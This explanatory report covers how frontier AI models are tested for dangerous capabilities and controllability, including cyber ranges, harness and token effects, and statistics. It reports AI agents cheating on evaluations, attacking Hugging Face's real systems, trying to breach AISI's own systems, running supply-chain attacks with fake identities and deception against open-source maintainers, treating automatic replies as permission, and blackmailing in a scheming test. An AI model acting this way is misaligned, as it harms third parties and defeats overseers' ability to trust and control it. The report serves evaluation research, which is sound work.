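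*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI agents that attacked several simulated networks, with and without other AI agents defending them. The attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without defenders, depending on the network, and 0% to 55% of the time with them. In one scenario with 15 computers, the defender kept the attacker out of all of them. A range without defenders may therefore greatly exaggerate what a model could do to a well-run company, though AI defenders are a stand-in for a human security team.

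AISI then built a better-protected range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers did not plant a route in, and they added protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that blocks suspicious activity on individual computers. AISI told the agents what to achieve but nothing about how.

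Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved the best result on an easier range, The Last Ones, in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Nobody could have predicted from the easier range how far apart these models would be on the harder one.

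A typical successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security reports a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, but The Jakarta Post reports just over five hours, which may refer to a single fast run.

AISI described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money, better software around the model or human guidance could improve the results. But some features of the test made the attack easier. AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and no human team was responding to the attack. A misconfigured router also let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive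 Capabilities* reported.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside evaluator Irregular, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in various targets, but did not find that it could successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy. OpenAI's cyber thresholds also depend on the word "hardened", and a developer that relies on it needs to specify which protections it means before building the range.

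### A laboratory trial with beginners

In biology, a model's good score on a written test can be a poor guide to what people achieve with it in a laboratory. AISI has found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners do the physical work.

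The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

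Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks: measuring out small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

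The researchers' main measure, announced in advance, was success at all three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters to AI making it more than two and a half times as high.

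The trial was too small for such a rare outcome. The researchers planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Given the success rate they actually saw in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a group of 77, that would mean nine or ten successes instead of about five. The trial's main result therefore can't rule out an effect of that size.

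Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. On the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

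The researchers also combined the five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval. The interval includes 1, so AI may have made no difference. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a test planned beforehand.

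Several findings from the records may explain why excellent test scores did not lead to many more successes. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

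None of this gives an upper limit on the danger. The trial used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones, and people have had more practice using AI models. But the laboratory was fully equipped and the tasks were separate, whereas an attacker would have to obtain the equipment and combine the steps.

Realism also made the trial slow and labour-intensive. Participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the results came out nearly eight months after the first session. A developer with a few weeks before a launch could not wait that long, but it could run such a trial from time to time to find out how well its quicker tests predict what people achieve. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies so that researchers can plan the next trial with a realistic estimate of how many beginners will succeed. Two of the funders, Sentinel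 Bio and the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### How tests go bad

A test becomes *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. AISI's short cyber tasks became saturated in the spring of 2026. Six of them would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

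AISI kept the limit for its time-horizon estimates anyway. Without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon, and a constant limit makes old and new models comparable. As a result, the published figures understate what the newest models can do. A saturated test is still useful for identifying models that are well behind, but a top score on it doesn't show how much more the model could do. If the hospital threshold lay beyond the hardest task in the test, the developer would not know whether the assistant had reached it.

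Harder tests are the usual remedy, but they may not stay hard for long. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI said a model solved the Zero Energy test "the first time we used it". Developers also have to keep test questions out of training data, because a model that has seen the answers may score well without having the skill.

Individual tasks can be faulty too. An impossible task lowers every model's score, while one with an accidental shortcut raises the scores of models that find it. If errors make 20 of a test's 100 tasks impossible and the developer sets its threshold at 85, no model can reach the threshold, however dangerous it is. Testers can catch many such errors by having a person solve each task first and by reading the record of what the agent did.

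Those records matter for successes as well as failures. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most likely to search the internet for solutions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An agent that looks up the answer shows some resourcefulness, but its score is weak evidence of the skill the task was meant to measure.

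One task had no solution because AISI had set it up incorrectly. An agent working on it went outside the task and tried to get into AISI's own testing systems through an external service, which set off a security alert. AISI acknowledged that the attempt might have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

### Keeping the test contained

Testers who give an agent hacking tools, switch off its safeguards and tell it to break into a network create a hazard. They need to plan how to contain the agent while they plan the tasks.

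For the simulated hospital, the most basic measure is *isolation*. The test network has no connection to the internet or to the developer's other systems, and any software the agent needs is already installed on it. The testers also limit the *scope* of the attack by specifying which computers the agent may access. They should enforce these limits with network controls as well as written instructions, because the instructions work only if the model obeys them.

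*Live monitoring* lets testers see what the agent is doing while they can still intervene. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted almost 43 hours, too long for people to do all the monitoring themselves, so testers also need automatic alarms and someone on call at night. A *stop procedure* specifies in advance which events end a run, who has the authority to end it, how to cut off every copy of the agent, and who to warn if it has reached someone else's systems. It should also preserve the records so that investigators can find out what happened.

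Isolating a model makes a test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new range with an existing one. It left internet access on to reproduce the conditions of a capable human attacker, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It ran the agents in virtual machines (computers simulated in software) to keep them away from its other systems.

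In some of those runs, agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted against real people. They tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. They also created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer, as Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. AISI's virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's infrastructure but did not protect people on the open internet.

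AISI then studied this kind of behaviour in simulations, where a malicious change to a software project can't harm anyone. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the work still to be done. Later that month, it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had carried on with the attack.

A more serious failure had occurred in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder described this as an attempt to obtain a test's solution. METR, which investigated the incident, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

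OpenAI's monitoring also failed to catch the attack in time. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. It took OpenAI until 20 July to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them, and later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

Simulating the internet would avoid some of these dangers, but a convincing simulation is hard to build. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it placed an open-source agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent worked out AISI's name, inferred the identity of one of the people running it and reconstructed part of the history of their research.

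## Drawing out full ability and reading a low score

When an AI model completes a hard task by fair means, testers know it can do the task, but a failure tells them much less. The model may lack the skill, or it may have run out of time, lacked a tool, refused the task or made a mistake it would not repeat. It may also have underperformed on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. A score is usually a *lower bound* on ability, because someone who tries harder may get more out of the model. A developer that mistakes a failed test for a lack of ability may release the model without safeguards it needs.

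Scores can also be too high. A model may cheat, or testers may adjust their prompts and tools on the same tasks they use for scoring. AISI avoids the second problem by adjusting its methods on one set of tasks and testing models on another.

Testers use elicitation to raise the lower bound until it is close to what a real attacker could achieve. How much effort this takes depends on the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum recommends considering how much the relevant adversaries would invest and which techniques they could use. The criminal in the hospital example has a few thousand dollars and ready-made tools, while a foreign intelligence service might have a stolen copy of the model and a team of engineers.

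### The software around the model

A *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. The hospital attacker might use an ordinary commercial coding program as a harness. A richer group could write its own, and next year's programs will probably be better than today's.

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. The scores reflect how efficiently a model plays compared with people, not the share of games it solves. ARC-AGI-3 tests general reasoning and does not measure any dangerous capability, but the results show how much a harness can change a score.

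The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. With this harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record grows too long, this harness replaces earlier parts with a summary, a technique called *compaction*.

The two scores also came from runs with different settings for how much the model reasons, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. The best run on the Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so spending more does not necessarily make up for a poor harness.

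OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra later showed a large effect from the same two features. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, already use both, so the official harness understated what ordinary customers could get from the model.

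Both kinds of score are useful. A common harness allows a fair comparison between companies, but a developer assessing danger needs the higher score, because attackers can use whichever harness works best. Comparing scores from different harnesses can also mislead people. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

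The effect is often smaller on other tests. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses across five models on tasks that involve web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best harness than with its worst. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One harness also had different web tools from the other two, which may account for part of the gap.

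Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. With the faulty runs excluded, the strongest Anthropic model instead gained the most on the harder tasks. Starace also cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a programming benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from a public leaderboard for AI agents and found that the harness sometimes matters nearly as much as the model.

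A specialised harness is not always better than a general-purpose one. METR (2026) compared its general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their models, and neither product seemed to improve the results for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Testers can't be sure in advance which harness will suit a new model, so they need to try several.

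Changing the harness can also affect measures of behaviour, because some harnesses change the format of the questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model scoring 90% on a multiple-choice bias test could score 99% on the same questions without the answer options.

### Tokens, time and money

A test's limits on tokens, steps or running time represent how much time and money an attacker would spend. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that when AISI and Irregular set unusually high limits, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical tests allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

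These longer runs are affordable. With the 50-million limit, AISI's average run cost about $10 and its most expensive cost less than $60. The hospital attacker could pay for 300 average runs with $3,000.

AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds between five and six percentage points. Gaining another five or six points would take another 50 million tokens.

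Longer tasks generally require more tokens, so a low token limit cuts them off first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the strongest models' time horizon on cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, from about 2 hours to about 14. According to AISI, the 14-hour figure is slightly beyond what the tasks can measure directly, because the longest takes an expert 12 hours.

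The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Over the past year, the trend in these time horizons was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A developer that tests every model with the same low limit will understate each new model's ability by more than the last, even though the comparison may seem fair.

Extra tokens help more on some tests than on others. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* raised the token limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from 64,000 to 5 million, and the average score rose by about 12 percentage points. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. A hacking agent can see whether it has got into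 a computer, but a model giving medical advice may have no way to tell whether its answer was right.

Testers can check whether a limit was too low by looking at how fast the score was still rising when the test stopped. The paper measures this as

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where B is the token limit, y(B) is the score at that limit and y(B/2) is the score at half of it. The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the coding assistant solves 37% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 40% with 10 million, g is 3/0.301, or about 10. The researchers treat a value below 1 as a sign that the score has levelled off. On AISI's short cyber tasks, all ten models they examined were still above that value at 50 million tokens.

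Even a score that has stopped rising may not be the model's limit. If the harness keeps deleting what the model has learned, extra tokens may help little until someone fixes the harness.

### Refusals and further training

Suppose testers give the assistant 100 hacking tasks. It refuses 40, solves 30 and fails the other 30. Its score is 30%, but it solved half of the tasks it attempted. If it was able to solve all the tasks it refused, it would have scored 70% without the refusals.

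The Frontier Model Forum describes keeping "low-refusal models", versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions, for testing. Their answers represent what an attacker could get by rewording requests to avoid refusals, which even people with few resources can currently do. The Forum says this testing is appropriate at least until safeguards become much harder to bypass.

Developers can also train the test version on the dangerous task itself, for instance with worked examples of similar attacks. This simulates what someone could do after stealing the model's weights, or after downloading them if they are public. Some companies also let customers train a model further without giving them its weights. The studies of harnesses and token limits described above tested models without such training, so even their best scores don't measure what the models could do with it.

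A developer might reasonably skip the extra training if it is confident that nobody can steal the model and it doesn't let customers train it. Its conclusion about danger would then depend on its security, and it should say so. Heavy elicitation can exaggerate what a weak attacker could do. The Forum distinguishes between simple faults, such as a bad prompt, limits that certain attackers might overcome, and real gaps in the model's ability. Reporting one score for ordinary tools and another for full elicitation would help readers tell these apart.

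### How to count cheating

How testers score finished runs can also change a result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task it would complete half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same type of harness. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. METR got three very different estimates depending on how it counted the cheating attempts.

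| How METR counted cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure may understate the model's skill, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it avoided. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have revealed the most about a strong model.

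A simple version of the curve that testers fit to such results shows why the estimates are so far apart:

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose b is 1 and the longest tasks take 16 hours. Then h is 16 hours if the model completes half of those tasks, 144 hours if it completes 90%, and 304 hours if it completes 95%. A few disputed results on the longest tasks can change the estimate by hundreds of hours.

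Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR's tasks take people a day at most, so the 270-hour estimate depends almost entirely on extending the curve beyond the data.

METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and other test scores OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may be correct, but it relies partly on the developer's own evidence. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Clarifying the rules, closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would produce better evidence than rescoring the old attempts.

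### What ten runs can show

Because long tests are expensive, testers often run each one only a few times. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder reported, and a newer one in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to be sure that the newer checkpoint is better.

If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the chance of three or more successes would be about 2.5%, and if it were 65%, the chance of three or fewer would be about the same. Rates between these two values are reasonably compatible with the result.

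In the invented hospital attack example, the threshold was a 30% success rate among beginners using the assistant. If three of ten volunteers succeed, the developer can't tell whether the true rate is well below 30% or twice that. Even if all ten fail, the confidence interval extends to about 31%, so the result doesn't quite rule out a true rate of 30%. Small samples also make it hard to detect rare misbehaviour.

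*Fisher's exact test* can compare the two checkpoints. Together they had nine successes in 20 runs. If those 20 results were divided at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if this figure is below 5%. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but the difference between three and six successes is weak evidence for this.

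If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. At roughly $85 a run, the cost for Claude Opus 4.6, the 84 runs would cost about $7,000. Repeating one task reduces uncertainty only about that task. To learn how the assistant would do against hospitals in general, the developer needs to test it on several networks.

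### Several attempts at the same target

Attackers may not care about the average success rate if they can keep trying until an attempt works. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 30% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 83% in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵) and about 97% in ten. A model that usually fails could therefore be very useful to a patient attacker.

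The accuracy of this calculation depends on the estimate of p. If the 30% comes from three successes in ten runs, the 95% interval for p means the chance of success over five attempts could be anywhere from about 29% to more than 99%.

The attempts also need to be independent, with the same chance of success each time. A model might average 30% on a benchmark because it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others. Five attempts would then do no better than one. Testers can check for this by recording the results of repeated attempts separately for each task. In a real attack, a failed attempt might also alert the hospital, which could block the next one.

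The attacker also has to recognise a success. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper by AISI researchers, let models submit several answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Further submissions raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer by about 25 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was right, but by only about 9 when they were not. An attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, whereas a beginner following laboratory instructions may not discover a mistake until much later, if at all.

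Unlike adding more full attempts, dividing a fixed number of tokens among more attempts makes each attempt shorter. When the researchers divided one allowance among ten attempts, the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions that models solved at least once rose from about 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath this way than with one long attempt. On a hard task, a tester may therefore learn less about a model's ability from ten short attempts than from a single long one.

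Irregular proposes measuring the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and three succeed, the cost per success is about $33. Raising the token limit usually lowers this figure at first because more attempts succeed. Eventually the figure rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The most economical limit is the one with the lowest cost per success, but an attacker who needs only one success against a valuable target may be willing to pay much more.

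### Judging a claim that a model cannot do something

Suppose a developer announces that its assistant cannot take control of the simulated hospital network, because it failed all five attempts with a limit of 2 million tokens. A reader could check the claim by asking about the following:

- *Budget*: could the attacker in the threat model afford more? Two million tokens is far below the 50 million at which AISI's models were still improving.
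- *Attempts*: how many were there, and what success rate could they have missed? With no successes in five attempts, the 95% interval extends to about 52%.
- *Best harness tried*: did the testers try several, including the one the company's own customers use? They should also have used a version of the model that does not refuse, and read the records to find out why it failed.
- *Signs that the score still rises with effort*: did the assistant get further with 2 million tokens than with 1 million? If so, the testers probably stopped too early.
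- *Margin for later improvement*: how long does the developer expect its conclusion to hold? The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for better techniques or treating results as valid for a limited time. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected progress six months ahead and warned that it could not rule out a sharp break from the trend.

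## Testing whether a model stays under control

Controllability is harder to test than capability because nobody can list every situation in which customers will use the coding assistant. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats tests as proxies for behaviour in all these situations, and describes how well test results carry over to unfamiliar ones as a central research question.

More effort from testers brings a capability score closer to what the model can do, but when the test is of what the model tends to do, more effort can make the result less representative of its ordinary behaviour. If testers keep changing the situation until the model uses a password it happens to find, they learn that this can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use.

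Apollo Research, which tests models for *scheming* (covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend), compared an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with the released one. The released version schemed half as often when the prompt gave the model no goal and no encouragement, but there was no significant difference when the prompt pushed it strongly towards a goal. Whether Anthropic had improved the model therefore depends on which prompt is more like real use. Apollo also says that its tests measure both the ability to scheme and the propensity to do so, and that the two are hard to separate.

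Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that test results can vary for many more reasons when testing moves from a single model to a system, and then to several interacting agents.

### Four kinds of evidence

*Built scenarios* put a model in an invented situation that gives it a chance to misbehave. For example, testers could leave a password in a file and give the coding assistant a task that is easier to finish using that password. Scale AI's *PropensityBench* offers a model dangerous tools alongside safe ones, then puts it under pressure. OpenAI's scenarios for its GPT-6.2 models test, among other things, whether an agent ignores an explicit denial, hides an obstacle from the user or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. Every model faces the same situations, so a developer can see whether a new version behaves better or worse than the last.

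The main weakness of these tests is that their designers can steer the result. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options until it blackmailed him. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like.

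That July, AISI criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. A control for the blackmail test could use the same emails without the plan to shut the model down. If the model made threats just as often, a wish to survive would not explain them. This criticism weakens claims about a model's motives and how often it would misbehave, but it does much less to weaken the claim that the model can behave this way under some conditions.

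*Records of real use* can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. A user told an agent at OpenAI not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to include them. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported. Some of the agents tried to hide what they had done.

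Developers find only what their monitors detect, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. A developer's own staff may also use a model quite differently from how customers do. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for monitoring real use mainly to learn how often scheming occurs, including mild cases.

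OpenAI also combines real records with testing in what it calls deployment simulation. It takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point. For coding tasks, another model imitates the responses of the user's tools, using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. Transformer reported that in about 1 in 400 of the OpenAI employees' coding tasks in one simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to.

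A later simulation compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, or about one per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Sol's rate also differs from its earlier rate of 1 in 400, so the choice of tasks or the definition of misbehaviour probably matters about as much as the choice of model.

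*Written reasoning* may reveal why a model did something. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act. If the assistant uses a stray password, this text may show whether it misunderstood its permissions or knew it wasn't allowed to. The method works only if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities tested whether 13 models could change their reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words while solving a problem. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that the models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to about 15.4%. These low rates suggest that the models would have had trouble disguising their reasoning on purpose, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning that a model never writes down. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes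 that GPT-6 Astra writes shorter, more compressed reasoning than Sol, which gives monitors less to examine.

*Internal activations* are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Researchers can look for patterns in them with a *probe*, a simple classifier. To build one that detects deception, they record the activations while the model gives honest answers and while it gives deceptive ones, then fit a formula such as

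s = w · a + c

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, c is a constant and a high score s indicates deception. The probe does not depend on the model describing itself accurately. But if all the deceptive examples came from role-playing games, it may have learned to recognise role-play. Researchers also need access to the model's internals, which most outsiders lack. Goodfire, a company that specialises in this kind of analysis, is to study OpenAI's models during training, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports.

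### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, agents in AISI's cyber tests went beyond their targets and acted against an open-source project on the live internet. AISI then recreated this kind of situation in a full simulation and tested GPT-6 Astra in it before the model's public release. For this test, AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. It published the results that September.

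The agents had to carry out a security test against specified targets. AISI counted how often they completed a *supply-chain attack*, putting malicious code into software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the software was outside the scope of the test. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

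The attacks required sustained deception. Astra invented identities and used them to argue against accurate security reviews. It also made harmless contributions first to win a reviewer's trust, as Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes.

Unclear instructions may explain some of this. In the earlier incident on the live internet, AISI had not told the agents how they could and could not use their access, and OpenAI says AISI identified this as a possible cause. AISI therefore rewrote the instructions in the simulation to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

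Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Testers could repeat the runs with a reply that clearly refuses permission. If the attacks stopped, the problem would lie mostly in how Astra interprets vague answers.

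The rates also depend on skill, because a model completes an attack only if it tries and succeeds. Suppose Astra and Sol both tried in 40% of runs, but Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%. Their rates of completed attacks would then be about 29% and 6%, close to AISI's figures, even though both models were equally likely to try. AISI also found that Astra took a range of unsanctioned actions more often than the older models, so greater skill probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

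OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be correct, because a model can improve in one setting and get worse in another. OpenAI's simulation used its employees' ordinary coding work, which seldom gives a model a reason to attack anyone, while AISI studied a long hacking task with the filters off.

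To predict the number of such attacks in real use, a developer would need more than AISI's rate. A simple estimate is

attacks per day = N × q × r × (1 − s)

where N is the number of tasks a day, q is the share that offer a similar opportunity and motive, r is the rate of attack in those tasks and s is the share of attacks that safeguards stop. With a million tasks a day, one in 100,000 of them similar to AISI's scenario, and safeguards that stop 90% of attacks, Astra's 29.2% would mean about two attacks a week. If one task in 1,000 were similar, it would mean about 29 a day. AISI measured only r, and only in a simulation that the model may have recognised. It concluded that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but did not say how often.

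The live runs allow a rough check on the simulation. AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 1 of Sol's 35 runs on the live internet and in 9 of 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The 95% confidence interval for Sol is about 0.1% to 15%, which includes the 6.3% from the simulation but also much lower and higher rates. The comparison is also inexact because the live count covers any action beyond the test's limits, not just completed attacks.

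OpenAI later suspended the launch of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over the same kind of behaviour, according to Punto Informatico.

### Failures too rare to see

AISI needed few runs to observe a behaviour that occurred in more than a quarter of them, but many failures that would matter in a widely used product are much rarer. As with an attacker's repeated attempts, the chance of seeing such a failure at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the chance of a failure in each run and n is the number of runs.

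Suppose an AI assistant misuses a password once in 1,000 tasks on average. Testers who try 100 tasks have a 9.5% chance of seeing it. They would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when testers see no failures. They solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the highest failure rate, p, that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. It is a one-sided limit, so it is a little lower than the top of the two-sided intervals used for small samples above.

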